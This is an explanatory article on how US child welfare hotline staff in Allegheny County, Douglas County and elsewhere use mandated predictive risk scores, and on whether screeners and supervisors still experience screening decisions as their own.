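# Child welfare call screeners and caseworkers working with mandated algorithmic risk scores

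## How a hotline report becomes a screening decision

Child protection agencies in the United States receive reports of suspected child abuse or neglect, called referrals, and decide whether to investigate each one. Staff either screen a referral out, which closes it, or screen it in, which sends a worker to investigate. An investigation can lead to services for the family or, in the most extreme cases, to a child's removal into foster care. Since 2016, a small number of agencies have had their staff consult a computer-generated risk score when making this decision. The score, usually a number from 1 to 20, ranks a child's predicted chance of some later outcome, most often removal from home. Staff keep the formal power to decide, but whether they still experience the decision as their own depends a good deal on who does what between the phone call and the investigation.

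The best-studied case is Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which surrounds Pittsburgh. Its score is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, or AFST.

### One referral in Allegheny County

A referral reaches Allegheny County through its own hotline or through the state's, whose staff email the allegation to the county. According to the county Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), Pennsylvania law classifies an allegation of abuse or severe neglect as a "child protective service" report, which the county must begin investigating within 24 hours. Hotline staff cannot screen out these reports, which made up 17% of all reports in 2015. The rest are "general protective services" reports, mostly about less severe neglect, and staff decide whether to screen them in or out. Between April 2010 and May 2016, they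 screened out 52% of about 116,000 such referrals.

Suppose a teacher calls a call screener about two siblings who keep arriving at school hungry. Allegheny County had 23 screener positions in April 2019, with four people working on a weekend evening and up to 15 on a weekday afternoon, according to its Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). The screener writes down the allegation and the names of the children, the parents, the alleged perpetrator and any other adults at the address, then looks these people up in the county's data warehouse. The warehouse is unusually complete, joining child welfare files to records from jails, mental health services, drug and alcohol treatment and other programmes, and screeners could search it well before any score existed. Reading all these records takes time, and a typical referral needs 30 to 60 minutes.

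Once the details are in the case management system, a click produces the score. The software scores every child in the household, whether or not they are an alleged victim, but shows only the highest score. If one sibling scores 12 and the other 16, the screener sees 16. Screeners and their supervisors must run the score before they finalise a decision. They cannot change it, but they can send feedback if it looks wrong. As of April 2017, about a tenth of referrals produced no score because the county had only basic facts about the people involved, such as age, gender and address.

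The screener then sends a recommendation to a supervisor, who makes the final decision. The supervisor weighs the caller's account, the records, the score and the screener's view. The supervisor can close the referral, open an investigation or order a field screen, which is a visit to check on the child before anyone decides whether a full investigation is warranted. Field screens are mandatory for some referrals, including those involving a child aged three or younger. The software also selects an outcome for scores at either end of the scale, but the supervisor can override it.

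If the supervisor screens the referral in, a caseworker takes over. Neither the caseworker nor the courts can see the score. The county restricts access partly to limit stigma, because a high score might make a family look guilty before anyone has visited them. Under the policy in place in 2019, the score informed only the screening decision, but the Allegheny County Department of Human Services was considering a change to that policy.

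### Screening by team in Colorado

In Douglas County, Colorado, caseworkers make the same choice as a group. They meet as a "RED team" (for read, evaluate and direct) to review incoming referrals, and either recommend closing each one or assign it for investigation. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of 41 of these meetings, covering 207 referrals, or about five per meeting.

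The county's score is the Douglas County Decision Aide, or DCDA. Team members see a dial with a number from 1 to 20 and, next to it, a chart of the predicted removal rate for each score. During the study, the county randomly assigned teams to work with or without this display as part of a larger trial.

The setting affects what it is like to disagree with a risk score. An Allegheny screener reads the score at a desk and sends a recommendation to one person higher up. In Douglas County, the score is advisory, and a caseworker who thinks it is wrong can say so aloud to colleagues who have just read the same referral.

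### How a risk score is built and read

Developers begin with old referrals whose outcomes they already know. For the first version of the AFST, they used 76,964 records, each for a child named in a referral between April 2010 and April 2014. For each record, they reconstructed what the county's files would have contained on the day of the call, counting events such as jail bookings over the previous 90, 180, 365 and 548 days. This produced more than 800 variables. They then ran regressions on repeated random samples and discarded the variables that did not predict outcomes reliably, leaving 112.

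The developers also had to choose what to predict. The county had too few child deaths and near-fatal injuries to use those. Over nearly five years, they found 21 children who had suffered one well after an earlier referral. General protective services reports have no very meaningful official finding that maltreatment took place. So they used two stand-ins: whether a child would be removed from home within two years if the county investigated, and whether the child would be referred again within two years if it did not.

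The second version of the tool stopped predicting whether a child would be referred again. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons. Repeated calls can reflect a custody fight. Referrals are also the most racially disproportionate step in the process, so a model that predicts them tends to overrepresent Black children. Screening staff also became less likely to think that cases scoring high on this measure needed investigation, so their judgement had some part in the redesign. The tool now predicts only whether a child will be removed from home within two years, not how much danger the child is in at the time of the call.

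For this version the developers had 451 candidate variables and 45,801 records of children whose referrals the county had investigated. They fitted the model on 70% of the records and checked it on the remainder, using a method called lasso regression. An ordinary regression gives each variable *j* a weight β<sub>j</sub> and picks the weights that make the prediction error as small as possible. Lasso adds a charge for the weights themselves:

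minimise: prediction error + λ × (|β<sub>1</sub>| + |β<sub>2</sub>| + … + |β<sub>n</sub>|)

The number λ sets the size of the penalty on the variables' weights. A variable keeps a nonzero weight only if it reduces the error by more than the penalty its weight adds. Otherwise its weight is exactly zero and it drops out of the model. In Allegheny, 126 variables remained.

The fitted model produces a probability for each child. The developers rank these probabilities and divide them into twenty equal groups, so a score of 20 marks the top 5% of children in referrals, a 19 the next 5%, and so on. Because the score is a rank, a 16 does not mean twice the risk of an 8.

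A child's rank on the Douglas County risk scale can be very different from the child's chance of removal. When Eiermann and colleagues' transcripts were collected, a child with a score below 9, in the bottom two-fifths of the scale, had less than a 5% chance of removal within two years, and a child with the top score of 20 had a 35% chance. About two in three children who score 20 will therefore stay at home, so a worker who expects a removal at that score will be wrong more often than right, although the child's risk is at least seven times that of a child in the low group.

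A score of 20 may not mean the same thing in different counties. The Douglas County Decision Aide uses 460 predictors, and its developers trained it on records from the Denver area outside Douglas County. It doesn't consider parents' criminal records, while the Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses jail data.

The usual measure of such a model's accuracy is the "area under the curve", the chance that a randomly chosen child who later went into foster care has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who did not. Random scoring would give 50%. The second version of the AFST reached 76%, with 74% for Black children and 77% for others. The developers had reported 77% to 78% for the first version, until they noticed that siblings had been split between the data used to fit the model and the data used to check it, which inflated the result. The county's corrected figure was 70%.

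People who work with these models misread the measure too. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2026) reports a value of 0.830 for that county's score and describes this as the model "correctly" classifying 83% of cases. The value means only that the model puts a random pair of children in the right order 83% of the time.

### The older checklists

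Most American agencies use no such model. They rely on forms that workers complete by hand, the best known of which belong to a family called Structured Decision Making. The worker answers a fixed set of questions about the family and the allegation, and fixed rules or weights turn the answers into a risk level or a recommended response. *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), an issue brief from the federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF), calls these manual tools slow to complete, open to human error and influence, and minimally accurate at prediction. ACF is promoting their replacement and helping to pay for it, so its assessment is that of an advocate. Allegheny makes the narrower claim that its score did better than Structured Decision Making at identifying the highest category of risk.

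For the worker, a checklist and a risk score differ mainly in where their inputs come from. The worker answers the checklist questions, so a worker who dislikes the result can see which answer produced it, even if the form constrains the decision in other ways. A risk score comes from records that other people made, often years earlier and for other purposes. The second version of the AFST also uses the type of allegation, which the screener enters, but the score can't reflect the caller's tone or a detail that fits no field in the database.

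### From one county to a federal programme

Child welfare agencies began to adopt formal risk assessment in the 1990s. In 2014, Allegheny County asked for bids on a more automated system, and it hired a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. The county complained that existing practice was inconsistent. A father's recent trouble with the law might weigh heavily in one referral and go unnoticed in the next, and nobody could tell how often that happened.

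The researchers' review of past decisions seemed to support this. Staff had screened out one in four of the children whom the model would have placed in its highest-risk group, and had screened in 48% of the lowest-risk cases, of which only 1% led to a removal within two years. But the researchers were judging staff by the outcomes that the model was built to predict. A screener may have been right to send someone to a low-scoring home because a child needed help that week.

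Allegheny County began using the AFST in August 2016 and says it was the first tool of its kind in child welfare. A second version replaced the first at the end of 2018. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) dates the full implementation of the lasso score to 27 October 2019, so an evaluation of "version 2" may leave out most of that version's first year.

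Oregon's Safety at Screening Tool, modelled on Allegheny's, started in December 2018 with 11 trained screeners, according to the Oregon Department of Human Services' *Safety Along the Life of a Case*. The tool used only the state's internal child welfare data and included a statistical "fairness correction" to counter racial bias. In May 2022 the department told staff that hotline workers would stop using it at the end of June. Ho and Burke (2022), in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*, reported that the stated aim was to reduce disparities in who gets investigated, and that the replacement was Structured Decision Making, a tool completed by hand. The announcement came weeks after their news agency, the Associated Press, had published a critical review of the Allegheny score. In Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services Ends Its Use of Child Abuse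 Risk* (2022), a department spokesman denied that press coverage had influenced the decision. The department would not tell the Associated Press which disparities had influenced the change, so Oregon's case is weak evidence about whether the tool had failed.

The list of current users is short. Brodsky (2026), in *Recognize*, a report that argues for the tools, names these:

- Allegheny and Northampton counties in Pennsylvania
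- Arapahoe, Douglas and Larimer counties in Colorado
- Los Angeles County
- Idaho, which has a statewide model for intake and for the supervision of investigations

The list in StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* (December 2025) adds New York City and still includes Oregon, more than three years after Oregon's hotline stopped using its risk model.

Los Angeles County scores a referral, from 1 to 10, only after the hotline has screened it in, so the score plays no part in the hotline's decision. Since 2021, investigations with a top score have received closer supervision, at first in three offices and by the summer of 2026 in nearly all of them. In July 2025, three offices also began using low scores to reconsider whether to investigate. Staff may review a referral and close it without an investigation if it falls in the bottom half of the risk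 distribution and meets other conditions, such as having no allegation of physical or sexual abuse. In the first five months, the system flagged 378 of 2,005 investigations for possible review. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues report that two of the offices hold group meetings for these reviews and the third holds shorter consultations. Participants in all three decide by consensus. Staff in all three also said the system sometimes flagged families whose scores were low mainly because there were few records about them, even though the hotline worker's written account clearly showed the need for an investigation.

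More agencies are preparing to test predictive models. In August 2026 the federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF) awarded $6 million to ten jurisdictions for three-year pilots: Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Some will use models to sort hotline calls, and others will apply them to foster placements or paperwork. According to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*, the head of ACF, Alex Adams, said every funded project is for "decision support, not decision making". Nearly every agency that has adopted a score describes it similarly.

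### Discretion at the front line

Discretion is the room a worker has to choose between outcomes within the rules. The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the idea its standard form in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a study of public employees who deal with people face to face, such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers. Written rules never quite settle the individual case, managers cannot watch every encounter, and there is always more work than time. So these workers develop their own routines and shortcuts, and their choices largely make up government policy as the public experiences it. Eiermann and colleagues apply this to child welfare, where states set broad policy but local offices keep considerable discretion over which reports to investigate. They argue that workers in these offices have long experience and settled habits, and that when a new tool is introduced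 they may defer to it, correct for its flaws, use it only as a formality, or resist it.

Allegheny's hotline staff had limited discretion even before the risk score existed. State law gives them no choice on the most serious reports, and the county's rules on field screens limit their options on some of the others. For the rest, the screener talks to the caller and searches the records but can only recommend a decision. The supervisor makes the decision, usually based on a call that the screener took.

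## What it means for a screening decision to be the worker's own

In Allegheny County, a screener and a supervisor can both call the same referral "my decision" and mean different things by it. The phrase can refer to at least four things:

- Authority: the agency's rules let the worker choose the outcome.
- Influence: the worker's judgement makes a difference, so the referral would have gone another way if the worker had seen it differently.
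- Agreement: the worker thinks the outcome is right.
- Answerability: the worker has to explain the outcome to other people, and takes the criticism if they object to it.

A worker can have any of these without feeling that they do. A supervisor may have the right to close a referral and still feel unable to. Ownership of a decision is the worker's own sense of these things, so reading the agency's rules isn't enough to establish it.

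### How the four come apart

A supervisor who reads a report and thinks the family needs a visit will usually order one and defend the choice if anyone asks. But *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes an Allegheny supervisor, S2, who had sent some high-scoring referrals for investigation against their own judgement because of pressure within the agency to follow the score.

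S2 had the authority to do otherwise. *Predictive Risk Algorithms* (2024), from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, reports that supervisors use their power to override "regularly". S2 was also answerable, because caseworkers complained about having to investigate these families. But S2 did not agree with the decisions and could not easily explain them to caseworkers, who don't see the score. S2 also had little influence, because although S2 approved the referral, S2's opinion of the family did not affect where the referral went.

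A screener can be in nearly the opposite position, believing a recommendation is right but lacking the authority to make it final. For example, a screener may recommend closing a referral, but the supervisor opens an investigation instead. "I have very limited power," one Allegheny screener said in Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*.

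Even so, screeners probably have more influence than their authority suggests. Kawakami and colleagues watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half, or about six minutes each, much less than a screener spends on a referral. At that speed, a supervisor relies largely on the screener's write-up to understand the family. Staff can also affect the score through the allegation type they enter. One worker avoided going "super crazy on allegations" if that might raise a family's score unfairly.

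The caseworker who then visits the family had no say in the screening decision but must answer for it and explain to the parents why the county is at their door.

The case is harder when the worker agrees because of the score. Another supervisor, S3, described referrals that seemed "iffy" until a high score made S3 sure they needed investigating. S3 had authority, agreed with the outcome and would have to answer for it, but the score had settled S3's doubts. That didn't obviously make the decision any less S3's. A doctor who orders an operation after looking at a scan still makes the decision, though the doctor can see what the scan shows, while S3 got a number with no reasons attached. A fair test is whether S3 could have looked at the same high score, found the allegation trivial, and closed the referral without much trouble.

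### Watching screeners at work

Much of the evidence on how Allegheny's staff experience the score comes from Kawakami and colleagues, who were the first to study closely how the tool is used day to day. In July 2021, nearly five years after the AFST went live, they visited the hotline office twice within two weeks and spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors.

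The researchers used contextual inquiry, in which the observer sits with a worker like an apprentice. They asked staff to think aloud while making a recommendation or decision, but kept quiet while a screener was on the phone. They watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made with the score, and watched supervisors make 14 decisions. They only interviewed the other two supervisors.

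The researchers interviewed all 13 people, typically for about 47 minutes, about their backgrounds, their views of the AFST, its fairness and how it might improve. After the first visit, the researchers added questions about how staff learned what the tool does, how they discussed scores with each other, and whether they thought the tool had changed the number of investigations. The researchers sorted the notes and transcripts into 1,529 short codes and grouped these into broader themes.

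The main strength of this design is that the researchers could compare what people said with what the same people did. Nine screeners is also a fair share of an office that had 23 screener positions two years earlier. But seven scored recommendations are very few for estimating how often a score changes a recommendation. Only four of the nine screeners said they had ever done the job without the AFST, so most could not compare their work with and without it. To protect staff from their employer, the researchers also removed code names from the most sensitive quotations, so a reader can't tell whether two complaints about pressure came from one person or two.

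Cheng and colleagues drew on the same visits and 13 people, and also analyzed the county's records. A worker in one paper who seems to confirm a worker's account in the other may therefore be the same person.

### The screener who changed a recommendation

Most of the workers said the score played a fairly small part in their decisions, and some said it played none. One screener, C4, often agreed with the score but denied that it ever changed a recommendation: "I decide whatever I think." Another, C1, said there had never been "an instance where it caused me to change my recommendation".

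Researchers watched C1 change a recommendation from screen-out to screen-in after seeing the risk score. C1 explained, "I have to recommend it." The score was high, but not high enough for the software to select an investigation by default, and no rule stopped C1 from recommending that the county close the referral.

C1's claim may have been true when C1 made it, if it came before the referral. But the formal interviews took place towards the end of the observations, so C1 may have been denying something that had happened earlier in the same visit. Or C1 may have been thinking only of changes of mind. "I have to recommend it" is an odd thing to say about a family you have just become worried about. It sounds more like C1 still thought the referral should be closed but felt obliged to write something else. In that case the score changed C1's recommendation but not C1's opinion, and C1 might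 honestly not have counted it.

Whichever reading is right, the episode is a reason to be careful with workers' accounts of how a score influenced them. Workers can't observe what they would have decided without the score, so it is hard for them to know whether it changed their decision, especially if they saw it before forming a view. They are in a much better position to say whether they agreed with an outcome or felt pushed into it.

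The episode can't support much more than this. Kawakami and colleagues suggest that some of the workers underestimate the score's influence, but they describe only C1 changing a recommendation. C1 also had a researcher close by, which might make anyone more inclined to follow the official tool. Workers could also overestimate the score's influence, since one who says "the score made me do it" may have been about to do it anyway.

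C1's denial is still decent evidence about ownership. If C1 was sincere, C1 felt that the recommendations were C1's own, even though the score had changed at least one of them. A worker can therefore have a strong sense of ownership that is partly mistaken.

### What records, trials and interviews can show

Two studies used Allegheny County's records of past decisions, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined how far staff relied on the score, including when it was wrong. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) examined how closely different workers' decisions matched the score.

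Overrides are the easiest decisions in such records to interpret. If a supervisor closes a referral that the software had set for investigation, the supervisor's judgement changed the outcome. The supervisor probably also agreed with that outcome, since following the software would have been less work. Supervisors did use their authority to override. Cheng and colleagues found that, between August 2016 and May 2018, supervisors screened out 21.0% of the children whom the first version of the AFST had marked for mandatory investigation.

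The other 79% are much harder to interpret. Even before the AFST, staff screened in about 75% of the children whom the model would have ranked as highest-risk. The two groups aren't defined in the same way, so the gap between 75% and 79% doesn't measure the score's effect. But the 75% figure does show how often staff decisions would match the score if staff never saw it. Such agreement is expected because the software and the staff draw on many of the same records.

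Agreement also depends on who is deciding. Cheng and Chouldechova found that senior workers were far more likely than junior ones to screen in a referral, even when the score and other features of the case were the same. A senior worker who screened in 80% of all referrals regardless of the score, for example, would match 80% of the high scores without looking at them. A colleague who followed every high score against their own judgement would match all of them. An agency therefore can't tell from a high rate of agreement alone whether its workers are making their own decisions or deferring to the score.

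An experiment can isolate the score's influence better. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a field trial covering 4,681 reports. Teams could consult a score for a randomly chosen set of families and worked as usual for the rest. Because of this random selection, a systematic difference between the two sets is good evidence of the effect of access to the score. But that difference is an average, so if the score led teams to add some investigations and drop as many others, the overall rate could stay the same. And a team that ignores the score may still feel that the law or its workload left it no choice.

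Recordings of real meetings, such as the Douglas County transcripts, capture workers' reasoning as it happens, before they can misremember it as neater than it was. Eiermann and colleagues point out this advantage over interviews, although the teams knew that researchers would study what they said. Douglas County also told its teams to discuss the referral and reach a first assessment before opening the score. This lets researchers compare the teams' assessments before and after they saw the score, and C1's denial shows why that comparison is needed.

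Interviews are the best of these sources on agreement and pressure. When a supervisor reports assigning cases against their own judgement, that is good evidence that they felt constrained, but we can infer little from it about how many others feel the same or what managers would actually do to someone who overrode the score too often.

### Asking about responsibility directly

None of these studies describes asking child welfare workers to rate how responsible they felt for a decision. The closest is a county survey, cited by Cheng and colleagues, that asked Allegheny staff how confident they were in the AFST's ability to assess the risk of another referral or a removal. Staff were lukewarm. But confidence in a tool is different from feeling that a decision is one's own. S2 distrusted the score, which had once dropped from 14 to 7 for no visible reason, and still felt bound by high scores.

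Allegheny also hired a consulting firm, Hornby Zeller Associates, to study how the tool was introduced. The county's Department of Human Services says the resulting 2018 evaluation covers call screeners' experience, their reactions to the tool and its effects on practice. The department's description does not mention whether screeners felt responsible for their decisions.

Research in other agencies has a similar gap. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) draws on interviews with 20 people, including caseworkers, supervisors and programme directors, about how algorithms affected their practice and what support they had when problems arose. *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies* (Farley, Loper and colleagues, 2023) reports 26 interviews in two county agencies about how useful staff found a screening tool. Supervisors especially saw the tool as a source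 of "accountability", which sounds like answerability but could mean either that a score helps a supervisor justify a decision to others or that it helps managers check up on the supervisor. These would feel very different to the supervisor.

Researchers in other fields do ask the question directly. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), a study of people reporting illegal online content with help from a language model, includes a questionnaire that would need little rewording for a hotline. Participants rate, from 1 to 7, whether they felt in control, whether they felt responsible for the outcomes, whether they were "just following" the suggestions, and whether they could easily override them. These four items cover authority, influence and answerability reasonably well, but none covers agreement, so S2's problem could go undetected.

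In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how limiting people's options through software affects how responsible they feel. They had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible responses. The software let some participants choose from all six and limited others to four, two or one. The last flight crashed whatever participants did, and they then rated their own moral responsibility on a seven-point scale.

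People with only one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and these three groups did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt. People with one option could also reject it, but rejecting it could not save the drone, and hardly anyone did.

This may also apply to a supervisor whose software has already selected an investigation. If the override feels like a real alternative, the supervisor may feel about as responsible as someone choosing freely. If it feels like the drone operator's right to refuse, the supervisor may lose that sense of responsibility. But this is a large extrapolation from novices watching short videos to professionals deciding about real families. S2's account also suggests a complication that the drone study did not test, because S2 had a working override but sometimes did not feel free to use it.

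## Mandatory scores, default decisions and the right to override

Whether an override feels like a real alternative depends partly on what the agency has made compulsory. With a risk score, that can be any of the following:

- Looking at the score: the worker must generate or read it before deciding, but may then ignore it.
- Starting from a default: the score selects an outcome, which stands unless someone with authority changes it.
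- Obeying the score: above or below some number the outcome is fixed, and nobody in the agency can change it.

In Douglas County, the score is advisory and triggers no default decisions. Allegheny County requires staff to run the score on every referral they have discretion over, and it sets a default to investigate at the high end of the scale and a default to close at the low end. According to Vaithianathan and colleagues, 24% of referrals fell under the default to investigate and 4% under the default to close when the county introduced its present system. For the other 72%, Allegheny's staff were as free to disregard the score as staff in Douglas County.

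Neither county's score is binding. In Allegheny, staff are bound by state law on the most serious reports and by the county's policy on field screens. The county loosened that policy when it launched the AFST. Until then, a field screen was compulsory for households with a child under seven. Afterwards, it was compulsory only for those with a child under four, with a few exceptions. Staff therefore gained discretion over some families when the software began selecting outcomes for others.

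### Allegheny's defaults since 2016

The first version of the AFST gave each child two scores, but only the one for removal from home could trigger a default. If that score was 18 or higher, the screener saw an alert reading "Mandatory-screen in". The county set this threshold to catch as many as possible of the children who had died or nearly died from abuse. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the flagged group in old records included 60 of 123 such cases (49%). This result is less impressive because most of these injuries had happened before the call or within 50 days of it.

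The second version dropped the word "mandatory", added an age condition and created a default for low scores. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince date the changes as follows:

| In force from | Default is to investigate | Default is to close |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2016 | Removal score of 18 or more | No such default |
| 29 November 2018 | Score of 18 or more, with a child aged 16 or under | Score of 10 or less, with every child aged 12 or over |
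| 26 October 2019 | No change | Score of 12 or less, with every child aged 7 or over |

The county calls these the high-risk and low-risk protocols. In April 2024 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services still gave the same score thresholds, but said the high-risk protocol required a child younger than 16. The on-screen message from 2018 also referred to children "Under Age 16". A household whose only child is 16 may or may not come under the high-risk protocol, depending on which description matches the software.

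A score of 18 or more triggers the default. Roughly 15% of children score that high, but about a quarter of referrals do, partly because each referral takes the score of its highest-scoring child.

If neither protocol applies, the screener sees the number on a bar running from green to red, labelled low (1 to 9), medium (10 to 14) or high (15 to 20). If a protocol does apply, its name replaces the number, so an 18 looks the same as a 20, and a 1 looks the same as a 12. Staff therefore see less about the score in the cases where going against it requires an override. The protocol cut-offs also don't match the labels. A 12 is labelled medium if there is a six-year-old in the house, but it triggers the low-risk protocol if the youngest child is seven.

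According to Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, only an intake supervisor can override either protocol, and overriding the high-risk protocol requires a written reason. So the protocol's decision is a default for the supervisor but closer to a fixed outcome for the screener, who can argue against it but can't change it.

### Three invented referrals

Suppose three calls come in on the same afternoon, and none of them alleges anything that state law would force the county to investigate.

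In the first case, a school reports that a 14-year-old girl has missed several weeks of class. She lives with her nine-year-old brother. The score is 19, but the screener sees "High-Risk Protocol" instead of a number, and the software selects an investigation by default. The screener can still recommend closing the referral, but a supervisor who agrees has to override the default and write down why. If the girl were 17 and an only child, the screen would show a 19 labelled "high", the software would select nothing, and the supervisor could close the referral without an override.

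In the second, a neighbour complains of shouting in a home with children aged eight and 11. The score is 13, so the screen shows the number and the label "medium". The supervisor has to choose, and neither choice counts as an override. If the score had been one point lower, the software would have selected closure.

In the third case, a relative reports that a house is filthy. The children are eight and 12, and the score is 5. The low-risk protocol applies and the software selects closure, so sending anyone out now requires an override. Before 26 October 2019, the protocol would not have applied because one child is eight, and the supervisor could have chosen freely. If the family also had a three-year-old, the protocol would not apply today, and a field screen would be compulsory.

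A supervisor might close the first two referrals because the callers described nothing dangerous, but the county would record only the first closure as a departure from the tool.

### "Mandatory" on the screen, optional in the policy

Before launching the tool, Allegheny County asked two ethicists, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, to review it. They advised giving experienced staff room to exercise judgment about families with high scores. The county's Department of Human Services agreed in its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), describing the score as one more piece of information that "should never override the workers' clinical judgment" about whether to investigate. In a three-hour session before the launch, trainers told staff that they could close referrals with high scores and investigate those with low ones.

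Screeners then saw an alert containing the word "mandatory". In an account dated the same month as the policy statement, the developers described screeners as "required" to accept these referrals, although supervisors could override the requirement.

A default decision is compatible with the right to override it if overriding is easy and nobody minds when it happens. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services said in 2019 that it chose defaults because it worried that the score would otherwise have too much power, which makes them a softer substitute for a binding rule. But it also reported, with some disappointment, that the defaults had produced "only minimal additional concurrence with the model", and that it was considering a stronger approach for very high and very low scores. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince describe the 2018 protocols as a way to standardise most of the decisions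 in both groups. An agency that wants most decisions to follow the default is asking staff to do more than consider the score.

By 2019 the department was putting "mandatory" in quotation marks. On the question of whether staff would be afraid to "defy the score", it reported that in the first full year they had investigated just 63% of the referrals marked mandatory and about 30% of the lowest-scoring referrals. Supervisors clearly could override the score and often did, though some who followed it may have felt as S2 did.

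### Screeners' first reactions

The county hired a consulting firm, Hornby Zeller Associates, to study the tool's launch. The firm's January 2018 evaluation, published by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, draws on interviews with 23 administrators, supervisors and screeners in July 2016, just before the launch, and a dozen more interviews with staff and outsiders four months after it. The firm also surveyed the screeners, who numbered about 21, in September 2016 and again in early 2017. Sixteen replied to the first survey and 18 to the second.

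The interviews show that screeners gained a larger official role in decisions when the AFST arrived, even as software began to select some of the outcomes. Before August 2016, screeners gathered information and often gave their opinion, but supervisors made the decision. With the AFST, the county also asked screeners to rate the risk and safety of each referral themselves and to make a formal recommendation, which the supervisor would approve or change. The system locked the screener's own ratings once the score appeared. One screener wanted this changed so that they could adjust a recommendation later, but the lock preserved a record of what the screener thought first.

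The second survey asked how often screeners used the score to inform their recommendations. Seven of the 18 answered always or mostly, six sometimes, and five rarely or never. Three of those who didn't use it explained that they had made up their minds before running it. These answers show that people can look at a score as required and still not use it. The question excluded mandatory referrals, so the answers don't show how people respond to a default.

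The 18 screeners had mixed opinions of the score. Half were confident that it could assess risk accurately, and 15 had at least occasionally seen a score that looked wrong. One complained that it "frequently has nothing to do with what is actually going on". Eight thought the tool would strengthen screening, eight expected no impact, and two thought it would make screening worse. In written comments, some screeners expected the mandatory flags to change practice, and others objected to having them on families who already had an open case.

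The firm treated low use as a problem of "buy-in". It suggested that the county might set targets, such as having 85% of screeners use the score always or almost always by the end of March 2018, more than double the survey figure. Such a target would have fit poorly with the county's policy of putting clinical judgment first, because a screener who read every score carefully but found most of them unhelpful would have counted against it.

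### What a 61% concurrence rate can't tell us

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports a concurrence rate of 61% from 1 December 2016 to 29 November 2018 in a footnote to its *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Of every 100 referrals that the software marked for investigation, staff investigated 61 and closed 39.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the default decided 61 cases. Suppose that staff would have investigated 50 of those 100 families if the software had selected nothing. The 50 is invented, but some such number must exist, since many of these families would have worried any screener. Then:

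61 investigated − 50 who would have been investigated anyway = 11 changed

On these figures, the default changed the decision on only 11 referrals in 100. Its effect may have been even smaller, because staff also learned from the flag that the family's predicted risk was high, and some supervisors may have acted on that information rather than on the preselected outcome.

The result depends entirely on the invented baseline, and the real one is hard to establish. If it were the 75% from the county's older records, the flag would appear to have cut investigations by 14 per 100 referrals. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that in the 19 months before the launch, staff had screened in 50.8% of the children who would have met the later high-risk protocol. With that baseline, the flag would appear to have added about ten investigations per 100. Neither comparison is sound, because the groups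 differ and the 50.8% is a share of children while the 61% is a share of referrals. Staff were also investigating a smaller share of all referrals by this time, 41.4% compared with 45.5% in a year before the tool.

The override rate can also depend on whether children or referrals are counted. Cheng and colleagues' figure of 21% of flagged children looks hard to reconcile with the county's 39% of referrals. Counting children gives large families more weight, which could explain part of the gap if supervisors were more reluctant to close referrals with several children. The periods also differ slightly, but these two differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

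An override doesn't always mean that a supervisor disagreed with the score. Until September 2017, staff typically closed new reports about families who already had an open case. These families often score high, and one screener told Hornby Zeller that active cases were "always high or mandatory", so some of the 39 closures were probably routine. The department gives a different explanation. It says that many of the flagged children were older and that the allegations about them didn't feel like abuse or neglect to staff.

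The 61% figure is also out of date. Between late October 2019 and early October 2020, staff screened in 81.9% of children under the high-risk protocol. But by then the county required a full investigation of most new reports about families with open cases, which would have raised the rate even if supervisors had become no more inclined to follow the score.

A comparison of referrals scoring 17 with referrals scoring 18 would be better evidence about the default than any of these rates, because the two groups of families differ little in predicted risk but only those scoring 18 trigger the protocol.

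### For and against a default

The best argument for a default is that people don't look equally hard at every family. Some screeners told Hornby Zeller that before the AFST they searched the county's data warehouse for nearly every report, while others said they did so less than half the time. A search usually took 10 to 15 minutes, but several screeners said it could take an hour or more for a family with a long history.

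In late 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the hotline was short of staff and calls were rising, so screeners began sorting referrals into piles by how serious the allegation sounded. Some referrals in the "likely not serious" pile turned out to have high scores when someone ran the tool, sometimes a week or two later. Managers had not known about the piles and found out partly by luck. If staff run the score promptly, a default at least ensures that a supervisor must decide deliberately before closing a high-scoring referral.

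In their ethical analysis, published by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, Dare and Gambrill argue that it is fair to compare predictive models with how people decide now, not with a tool that makes no mistakes. They say the models make fewer errors than even very good professionals and can serve as an imperfect check on known weaknesses in human judgment.

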